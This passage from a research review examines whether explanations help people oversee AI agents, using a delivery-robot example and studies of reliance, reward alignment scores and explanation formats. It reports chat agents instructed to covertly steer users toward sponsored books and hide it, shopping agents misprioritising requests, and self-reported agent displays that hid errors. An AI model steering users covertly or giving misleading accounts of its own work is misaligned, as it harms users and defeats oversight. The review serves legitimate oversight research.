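An overseer who gives collisions a weight of 10 would rank the delivery robot's routes D, A, C, B. The robot, which gives them a weight of 20, ranks the routes A, C, D, B. They agree on the order of four of the six pairs of routes and disagree on two, so the score is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The score doesn't show which weight is wrong, but the two mismatched pairs help identify it. In both, the overseer prefers D because it saves time, while the robot prefers the route with fewer collisions.

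The score can be perfect even when the weights are wrong. If the overseer ranked only routes A, B and C, the rankings would be identical and the score would be 1, even though the robot's collision weight is twice the overseer's. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking examples of clearly different behaviour.

A user study tested the score with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The agent had to find food and water in a small grid and could not eat while thirsty. Participants saw 12 example runs, ranked from best to worst, and repeatedly chose which of two reward functions fitted the ranking better. A choice was a success if the chosen function trained the better agent.

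The success rate was 0.65 when participants saw only the reward functions and 0.93 when they also saw the score. Adding a chart of the two rankings raised it to 0.95. Three of the 11 participants made no mistakes even without the score.

The researchers generated the ranking from the time the agent spent without hunger, rather than getting it from a real expert. They also used that time to measure how well the trained agents performed. The score therefore compared each reward function with the correct standard. An overseer's own ranking might contain mistakes, and the score would then favour a reward function that reproduced them.

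A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human preferences and a harder task. Another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in each pair of video clips. All participants saw 15 of these pairs and the return that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the alignment score.

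Agents trained with those six participants' weights landed on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant but is uncertain with so few people. The average and standard error for the group of five match what we'd see if one participant's agent always reached the pad and the other four never did. The work was also slow. Participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it.

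The score also needs enough preferences to be reliable. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) applied it to a racing game and found that it predicted which agents people would prefer only once the set of preferences was large enough. Its main experiments collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, probably too few for the score to help much. In the food-and-water grid, 12 ranked runs were enough, but these give 66 pairs to compare, and the grid was far simpler than a racing game.

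### Measuring explanations by repairs

If explanations help people find faults, they should also lead to better repairs. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark called EvalXRL that would measure this. A language model that writes code receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, which it can use repeatedly, and tries to repair the agent. The score is

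repair score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

where each term is an agent's performance on the task, and the main score is limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose the broken agent earns 40 points, a healthy one earns 100 and the repaired one earns 85. The repair score is 45/60, or 0.75. If the language model reaches 0.60 with no explanation method, the method gets credit for only the remaining 0.15. The benchmark would also measure how well the model does when it receives a plain description of the fault, as a rough upper limit.

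One of the planned faults, reward imbalance, is a clear case of misprioritisation. An agent moves around a six-by-six grid where a large treasure should be worth 10 points and a small one 1 point. The fault cuts the large treasure's value to 1.5, so the agent learns to stay near the small treasures. Reward decomposition could show how little the agent expects from a large treasure, but the language model would still have to work out that the value was too low. It could test this by raising the value, retraining the agent and checking its performance. An overseer whose own judgement is the only standard has no such check.

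Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse than no method at all, when its explanation accurately describes a symptom but draws attention away from the cause. Something similar happened in the strategy-game study by Anderson and colleagues, where a participant blamed a heavy weight for a problem caused by a faulty forecast.

The proposal contains no results, and none seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Results for a language model also might not apply to people, who read charts and text differently. Rachum and colleagues suggest comparing the two in interviews with about 12 people.

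### People overseeing language-model agents

Language-model agents can get priorities wrong because of how a user words a request. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes shopping agents that had to find a laptop with low weight and long battery life, where both were equally important. The agents often restated such requests correctly but then treated one preference as more important. Of the laptops they had inspected, they bought the one that was best on the first-named preference in 45 of 50 purchases when the preferences came in one order, and in 41 of 50 when the order was reversed.

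In their written reasons, the agents said that the user wanted to prioritise the first preference. A user could catch this error by comparing the reason with the original request. Someone who looked only at the purchase would see a good laptop and no sign of the error.

People may not notice that an agent has a different aim. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. In several conditions, a chat agent had instructions to steer them towards sponsored books, which made up a fifth of the catalogue. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the agent had favoured. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of the named books that were sponsored, with a score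 of zero for anyone who had noticed no bias.

| Condition | Accuracy at detecting the steering |
|---|---|
| Agent had instructions to persuade | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 35.1% |
| Agent had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 9.5% |

In the first of these conditions, only 22% of participants noticed any bias, but 80% of the books those participants named were sponsored. The difficult step was realising there was something to look for. Participants in the robot-route study did not have to do this, because every question was about whether the robot's plan was the best one.

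More detailed records of an agent's work do not necessarily help people find its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to check answers from an agent that searches the web, half of which were wrong. One display showed the agent's steps and screenshots. A new display added the agent's assumptions and a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met or not.

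Overall accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one. Judging by the paper's averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain came entirely from correct answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the original display and none with the new one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the original (3.6).

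The new display relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the list marked that requirement as met. The robot's explanations, by contrast, gave participants true figures they could use to find a better route. The study was small, and the web agent's errors were mostly not about priorities, but a list of requirements would be equally unhelpful if the agent had misjudged which of them mattered most.

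*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that people depend heavily on visible signs of failure. Its 36 participants worked with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a check, and sometimes had a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily found the faults when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects and still felt confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A wrong weight is usually a silent defect too, because the robot still delivers the parcel and no check fails.

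## How explanations produce unwarranted trust

An explanation may lead an overseer to approve a sacrifice that was wrong. An overseer who sees only that the delivery robot took route A and arrived five minutes late may ask why, but may see no reason to look further after reading that the robot avoided 0.4 expected collisions. This is a problem only if the sacrifice was wrong.

### Four outcomes of a judgement

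An overseer can accept or reject a sacrifice, and the sacrifice can be right or wrong.

| | Overseer accepts it | Overseer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sacrifice is right** | Warranted trust | Undue distrust |
| **Sacrifice is wrong** | Overreliance | Warranted rejection |

In this report, a sacrifice is right if the overseer would still approve of it after learning the true forecasts and everything the score leaves out. Researchers often call undue distrust "underreliance" or "undertrust".

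These outcomes don't show whether the agent influenced the overseer. An overseer who would have picked route A anyway has not relied on the robot by accepting it. Many researchers therefore ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's suggestion. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this design in 20 of them. It allows two more precise measures:

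relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = own answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

A person who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, while someone who can tell good suggestions from bad ones scores high on both.

Undue distrust can be more common than undue trust. In a quiz experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer.

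### What people say and what they do

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording which suggestions people accept. Raees and Papangelis point out that the two do not always match. A person may report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them, or may distrust a system but have to use it.

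People's reported trust in a system can also change while its performance stays the same. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed a system that drew boxes around objects in images. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers as right or wrong, even though it was equally accurate for both groups.

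This effect disappeared when people corrected a list of the words that best identified a text's topic, a choice that is partly a matter of opinion. An overseer who keeps correcting an agent's forecasts might therefore come to distrust even the good ones, while adjusting the weights the agent gives its objectives might damage trust less.

### How an average can hide the harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten of an agent's sacrifices is wrong. Without explanations, the overseer accepts 80% of the right sacrifices and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 95% and 60%.

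| Out of 100 sacrifices | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right ones accepted (of 90) | 72 | 85.5 |
| Wrong ones rejected (of 10) | 6 | 4 |
| **Correct judgements** | **78** | **89.5** |
| Wrong ones accepted | 4 | 6 |

With explanations, the overseer judges 89.5% of sacrifices correctly, up from 78%, but misses six wrong ones instead of four. Overall accuracy still rises because the overseer judges more of the right sacrifices correctly, and these are nine times as common as wrong ones.

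The explanations prevent 13.5 wrongful rejections and add 2 wrongful acceptances, so they do more harm than good if accepting a wrong sacrifice is more than 6.75 times as bad as rejecting a right one. This may well be true if a wrongful rejection only means that the robot has to plan again, while a wrongful acceptance lets it hit somebody.

The average also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If half of its sacrifices were wrong, the same explanations would lower the share of correct judgements from 70% to 67.5%. If about 43% were wrong, the explanations would leave the share unchanged. Many experiments use an AI that is wrong half the time, so their average accuracy is a poor guide to how well overseers would judge a more reliable agent. The acceptance rates for right and wrong decisions are more useful, because an overseer can combine them with the agent's actual error rate.

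Studies also differ in how they express the harm. In the example, the overseer accepts 60% of the wrong sacrifices, but only 6.6% of the accepted sacrifices are wrong (6 of 91.5). A researcher could report either figure as the rate of misplaced trust.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared explaining an AI's answer with showing only its confidence, in experiments with more than 1,500 people. Explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right, but in two of the three tasks they made decisions worse when it was wrong. Average accuracy hardly changed, so it did not reveal these effects.

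### An explanation as a sign of competence

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is competent. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people rated a system as more reliable and competent when it came with an explanation. Overall trust did not differ significantly between explanations in pictures, rules and ordinary language.

Even an explanation with little content may produce unwarranted trust. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a finding by Langer and colleagues that people notice when an explanation is missing but may be satisfied with an empty one. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), people tended to be more confident in wrong predictions when they saw more explanation.

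Explanations can also increase reliance on later decisions. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with help from an AI. One group saw only the AI's estimates. The others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- how much each feature of the house had contributed to the estimate;
- a single counterfactual, which gave one set of changes that would have lowered the estimate by €50,000;
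- an interval counterfactual, which gave a range of values for each feature instead of a single one.

For the delivery robot, a single counterfactual might be that it would have taken route B at 0.15 expected collisions. An interval would give the whole range for that choice, which is anything below 0.2.

At the end of the experiment, participants looked at 30 more houses and chose whether they or the AI should estimate each price. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations. The other two kinds of explanation had no significant effect. When the researchers hid three of a house's ten features, every group chose the AI most of the time, and the groups no longer differed significantly.

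The extra reliance may have been sensible, since participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the experiment did not vary the AI's accuracy, which Röber and colleagues say would have been necessary to tell whether the trust was warranted. Participants also made their choice before seeing the AI's estimate, so they could not accept its good estimates and reject its bad ones. Those who had seen intervals relied on the AI more, but in an earlier part of the experiment they were no better than the others at predicting its estimates.

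Unlike some studies, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations never raised the trust that people reported, and that they lowered it for the most accurate system. People distrusted a very inaccurate system whatever explanation came with it. An agent that makes obvious mistakes may therefore gain little trust by explaining them, but an agent that weights its objectives slightly wrong seldom makes such mistakes.

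### Fluent and confident wording

The form of an explanation can persuade people whether or not the decision is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice from data such as grades and debts, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the students.

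One group saw no explanation. The others saw which data had counted most towards the AI's suggestion, as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their first choice.

| Explanation and participants | Switched when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 73.3% | 76.7% |
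| Text, experience with AI | 36.9% | 51.1% |
| Bar chart, no experience with AI | under 73.3% | 72.6% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 59.0% | 53.0% |
| **All participants, with or without explanations** | **34%** | **48%** |

Text explanations were almost as persuasive to people without AI experience when the AI was wrong as when it was right. They misled people with AI experience only half as often, but bar charts misled experienced people more often than they corrected them.

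Participants' average accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestions to 72.3% afterwards, almost exactly what they would have scored by always following the AI. But when their first answer was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer a third of the time.

Spillner and colleagues did not test the figures for text and bar charts for statistical significance, and some may be based on few cases. They also collected this data in a second round with a different AI, which may explain part of the difference between these two formats and highlights or no explanation. The change of AI does not affect the comparison between text and bar charts.

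In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the content and tone of explanations separately. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture and description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The reasoning either was sound or contained a planted error. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the AI from 1 to 7.

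| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who missed an error rated their trust in the AI about as high as those who had read sound reasoning (3.12 compared with 3.23), while those who noticed an error rated it 1.99. Everyone answered the question about errors first, so some may have lowered their trust rating to be consistent with that answer.

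Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, which suggests that an overseer may not notice when an agent's explanation leaves out an objective. A contradiction is visible in the text, but the overseer has to think of the lift unprompted to notice that the robot's explanation never mentions it.

To vary the tone, the researchers added words such as "perhaps" or "definitely".

| Tone | Reported an error | Trust |
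|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

A confident tone significantly reduced the number of errors people reported but did not significantly change their trust. A developer who checked the effect of tone with a trust questionnaire would have missed the drop in reported errors. The figures for reported errors appear to include false alarms, where people reported an error in sound reasoning. Some of the drop may therefore be fewer false alarms, although Park and colleagues found that tone had the largest effect when the reasoning was missing steps.

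Other research on language models has found similar effects. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made 301 people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some people in another study considered a chatbot's answers more reliable than a web search because the answers "sounded reasonable". *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed that misleading explanations can lead even domain experts to trust a problematic model.

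The evidence is less clear in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates science and mathematics questions that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. The acceptance rates below follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
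|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones, so the explanations seem to have carried some information, although the paper concludes that they persuade people without informing them. With 25 people in each group, the small differences in acceptance of wrong answers could be due to chance. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation.

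### The effort of checking

People can catch a mistake in an explanation only if they read it closely, and often they don't. In 44.8% of cases in a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants made their final choice within five seconds of seeing the AI's suggestion. They took about half as long when the suggestion matched their first choice as when it didn't.

The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with all of them on that case, so they had little reason to read on. An overseer who already likes route A is similarly unlikely to study the explanation for it, so they may miss an outdated collision figure.

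Longer reading does not guarantee better checking. Participants spent about four times as long on their final choice with text as with no explanation, and text was also the most persuasive format for people without AI experience. Across all formats, final choices that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. (People probably spent longer on harder cases.)

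Showing people how a model works can make them worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they have too much to take in. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found this in experiments with 3,800 people.

### When explanations reduced overreliance

If people skip checking because it takes effort, an explanation that makes checking easy should reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. Whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could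 spot the mistake.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares. Solving a maze that large without help takes a lot of work, while following a highlighted route is fairly easy. In a small maze, a person can find the exit about as quickly as they can check the route.

The explanation's format mattered too. When the AI gave its route as a list of directions such as "left, left, up", people accepted as many wrong exits as they did with no explanation. When it showed the route as a line that turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Paying participants 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent also reduced overreliance.

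The result for written directions counts against the idea that any explanation makes an AI seem more competent, since people had an explanation and relied on the AI no more than before. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features that might encourage trust, which ordinary products often include. For instance, they called the AI's answers "suggestions" and avoided making it seem human.

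Explanations also helped people judge plans in a small study by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*. Thirty people judged a language model's plans, half of them wrong, for a robot that moves balls between rooms. They judged 76% of the plans correctly without explanations and 88% with them, and their trust did not change significantly. But the explanations included the correct verdict on each plan and described what was wrong with the bad ones, and participants still misjudged about one plan in eight.

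The AI's mistakes in both experiments were rule violations, such as going through a wall or trying to leave a room the robot was not in. An explanation can make such violations easy to see. Misprioritisation breaks no such rule, so an accurate description of route A does not reveal it.

### How far the evidence applies to tradeoffs

Most of these experiments concern classification or question answering, where each answer is right or wrong regardless of what the person wants. Most participants were members of the public. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were novices, who may know less about the task and have less at stake than someone responsible for an agent.

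The findings probably apply best to an agent's forecasts. An overseer at a desk cannot tell whether route B has 0.5 expected collisions, just as Palod and colleagues' participants could not solve the exam questions. Even if the figure comes from an old map, a clear and confident explanation will probably make it more convincing.

The weights an agent gives its objectives are different, because the overseer decides what they should be and needs no expertise to object to a tradeoff. In Sukkerd and colleagues' study of robot routes, where participants had exact prices for each objective, explanations made people less likely to approve plans with the wrong priorities. This is the most direct evidence on tradeoffs, and the effect is the opposite of what most classification experiments found.

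Without exact weights for time and collisions, though, an overseer may read that the time saved was "not worth" the extra collisions and adopt that view as their own. The experiments on exam questions and mazes could not detect this, because their correct answers did not depend on what participants wanted. Park and colleagues' study used moral verdicts, which are closer to this case, and people's trust closely followed their agreement with the verdict.

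An overseer also judges the same agent many times. The invented calculation treats wrong sacrifices as separate events, but a wrong weight produces the same mistake whenever similar options come up. An overseer persuaded by one explanation will probably accept the next one too. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies have examined how reliance develops over time.

Evidence from agents themselves is limited. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. He found some evidence that people trusted an agent more, and were more confident that it was correct, when it explained why it did one thing instead of another. In some situations, a full explanation did worse than none. These findings measure attitudes, so they don't show whether the extra trust was warranted.

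*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied how people supervised a language-model agent on everyday tasks. Some failed to notice that the agent had chosen an itinerary that conflicted with the task's written requirements, even when they controlled how it carried out its plan. Conflicts with an overseer's priorities are even easier to miss, because those priorities are often not written down.

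## Making an explanation easier to check

An overseer can't spot a wrong sacrifice by looking for a broken rule, as they could with a maze route that crosses a wall. They need something to check it against, which could be the agent's behaviour in other situations, the records behind its forecasts, or a judgement the overseer made before seeing the agent's choice. Researchers have tested designs for all three, mostly on tasks without tradeoffs.

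### Searching an agent's past behaviour

An overseer who suspects that the delivery robot is too cautious about boxes could look at what it does at other forks. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool for this kind of search. The tool records many runs of an agent in a simulator, and an expert defines simple facts for it to look for in each frame, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". Users choose from menus how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. The tool shows up to four matching clips at a time. The menus for a simulated motorway allow 30,000 questions. The tool doesn't need to read the agent's reward or policy, so it could work for an agent whose weights nobody can inspect.

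In a first study, 40 members of the public spent about ten minutes learning to use the tool. They then matched questions to clips and to written descriptions, and got about 90% right on four of the six tasks. They generally rated the tool effective but were neutral about its efficiency.

The second study tested whether the tool helps people find a fault. Its 13 participants were graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched a fixed set of 40 clips that an algorithm had ranked by importance. The simulated car drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen, then started trying to hit other cars. Participants saw two clips of this, suggested what triggered the change, and used their tool to test their suggestions. They scored 3 points for naming only the exact trigger, 2 for including it among several suggestions,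 and 1 for a partly correct answer.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | Fixed clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before testing their suggestions | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for the final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Named the exact trigger in the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while testing | 30 | 47 |

The group with fixed clips started with better suggestions and ended with worse answers. Three of the five abandoned the correct trigger for a broader one, and most said the clips made it hard to confirm or rule out an idea. Part of the drop is due to the scoring, because the final answer had to be a single trigger and could not earn 2 points. Sessions averaged 45 minutes. Amitai and colleagues had too few participants for a statistical comparison.

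These participants knew what the fault was and only had to find its trigger, whereas an overseer looking for a wrong weight doesn't know whether there is a fault. Clips also show what an agent did but not what it expected, so an overseer can't use them to tell a robot that weighs collisions too heavily from one with an old map.

The wording of a question can also hide the answer. One participant asked for clips that ended in lane 1, partly to see whether the agent would fail to get there. The tool only returns clips that match, so it could not show any failures. An overseer who asks for trips that start at a fork and end on route A will see the robot choose A every time. Specifying only the start avoids this problem.

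### Evidence for and against each option

Most explanations justify a choice the agent has already made. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes an alternative called evaluative AI, which need not recommend anything. The person picks an option, and the program lists the evidence for and against it. The person can also compare any two options, while an ordinary contrastive explanation compares only the recommended option with others. For example, the delivery robot's overseer could compare routes B and D, although the robot chose neither.

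Miller supports the idea with Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. Those who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for serious, infrequent decisions where people have time to explore, and expects it to take more mental effort than reading a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also warns of this extra effort. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI doesn't help people work out how much each outcome matters, so the overseer would still have to supply the weights.

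Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the approach with 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. For each feature of a house, such as its age, the program calculated

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this price band) / P(feature | the other price bands)]

A positive number counts in favour of the price band and a negative one against it.

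| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction and the evidence on that price | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 |
| The same evidence, without the prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 |
| Evidence on all three prices, without the prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 |

Showing the evidence on all three prices reduced overreliance by about 21 percentage points compared with showing the prediction, and the time people took did not differ significantly. But people also disagreed with the AI about 7 points more often when it was right. If these rates held for other agents, the second effect would outweigh the first for any agent that was wrong less than about 24% of the time. The design could still be worthwhile for such an agent if accepting a wrong sacrifice does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

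Evaluative AI offers little protection against bad evidence. In a smaller follow-up, all the evidence for one house pointed to a medium price, but the true price was high. Every participant who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium. In the same way, an explanation that lists 0.5 expected collisions as evidence against route B would mislead the robot's overseer if that estimate came from an old map.

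### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A less drastic design delays the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several versions, which they called cognitive forcing, in which participants had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or ask to see the AI's answer. Miller reports that these designs reduced overreliance slightly compared with ordinary explanations, but participants' overall performance did not differ significantly. Participants also liked them least. Le and colleagues add that such designs can take more time and lower trust.

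People who decide first may also ignore good advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who reviewed X-rays before seeing an AI's opinion were less likely to use its advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* gave their own answer before seeing answers from two AIs. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%, and they kept 98% of their correct first answers. No teams saw the AIs' answers first, so the experiment can't show how much the order helped.

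It did expose a weakness of deciding first. When a team's first answer was wrong, one AI agreed with it and the other AI was correct, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. An overseer who picks route A and then learns that the robot also picked A may feel similarly reassured, even though both could have relied on the same old map.

### Showing the evidence behind an explanation

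The overseer has to see where the robot's collision figure came from to discover that the map is old. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways of showing people the source of an AI's answers. Their 162 participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation but not the article. The last two columns of the table are approximate and were calculated from the reported averages.

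| What participants could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 74% | 91% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 81% | 84% |
| Language model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 41% | 98% |

The explanation was the fastest to use, but people who relied on it missed more than half of the wrong answers. They also trusted the AI more than the other groups did. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, because this group also accepted nearly all the right answers.

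The explanations in this study were unusually likely to mislead because the researchers instructed the language model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The model did sometimes object to a wrong answer. An agent that explains its own choice may also argue for it, but its overseer at least knows that the choice is the agent's own.

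Short extracts also have limits. When answers drew on several parts of an article, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the explanation or those with three paragraphs, though only the difference from the explanation group was significant. One line from a collision log may be enough to check a single forecast, but judging the whole route could require the full record.

People can also have both an explanation and the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about eight claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. Everyone could open two source documents with a click. One group saw only the verdict and how certain the AI was. The others also saw an explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty.

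Among people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. The explanations did not significantly change how often people relied on wrong verdicts, which was 36% overall. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents may have protected people from being misled. But every group had this access, so the study can't confirm that.

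People who used the documents more often tended to trust the AI less (a correlation of −.29), while those who used the explanations more often tended to trust it more (.26). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that reprints the study, treats the trust questionnaire as a measure of how much people felt they could rely on the AI, and reports that participants accepted 50% of verdicts when they used the documents and 64% when they didn't. Reading the documents may have made people more critical, but people may also have read them because they already distrusted the AI. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If that is typical, an overseer who already trusts the robot is the least likely to check its collision records.

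Checking evidence also takes time. In trial sessions without a time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. In response, the researchers limited people to five minutes per claim and asked them whether to rely on the AI, not whether the claim was true. An overseer who studies every record might also end up planning the route without the robot.

An explanation can cite its evidence. In the quiz tournaments, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. The researchers did not vary the explanations experimentally, so the AIs that cited clues may also have been better or had easier questions. Citations can also persuade without being informative. Quotations were among the best predictors of which explanation a team would choose, but not of whether the answer was right. The robot's explanation should therefore link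 to the dated collision log for route B so that the overseer can check the figure.

### An illustration with the delivery robot

An overseer could combine these designs to check the robot's choice of route. The following procedure is only an illustration, and none of the studies above tested it as a whole.

1. **State a collision weight.** Before seeing the robot's choice, the overseer writes down how many minutes a collision is worth. A range such as 8 to 12 will do.
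2. **See both routes with their forecasts.** The display gives the minutes, collisions, intrusions and battery use for A and B, with links to the records behind them. It doesn't yet show which route the robot took.
3. **Ask for the weight at which the choice would change.** For A and B, this is 5. The overseer's whole range is above 5, so A is the better route if the forecasts are right and the overseer agrees with the robot's other weights.

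If the collision log shows that route B has 0.15 expected collisions, not 0.5, the break-even weight w rises from 5 to 40, because A's total penalty is 15 + 0.1w and B's is 13 + 0.15w. Route A is then the wrong choice under both the overseer's weight and the robot's own weight of 20, so the map needs correcting.

If the log instead confirms the forecasts, the overseer can repeat the last two steps with route D. The break-even weight for D is 15, which is above the overseer's range, so the robot's choice of A shows that it gives collisions too much weight.

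An overseer who states the weight first will find it harder to settle on whatever weight would justify the robot's choice. In the closest test, by Buçinca and colleagues, participants committed to an answer rather than a weight. Sukkerd and colleagues' participants had exact prices supplied by the researchers. Le and colleagues tested showing options without a recommendation, and Irons and colleagues tested showing source material, both on questions with a correct answer. None of these experiments had people ask for a break-even weight.

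The procedure would also take time. The two routes have eight forecasts in total. If the overseer checked each one as quickly as participants in Irons and colleagues' study judged an answer from three paragraphs, checking the records alone would take about four and a half minutes, almost as long as the delay under investigation. That is too slow to do for every trip, but a wrong weight or an old map affects many trips, so checking a few close decisions could be enough to find the error.
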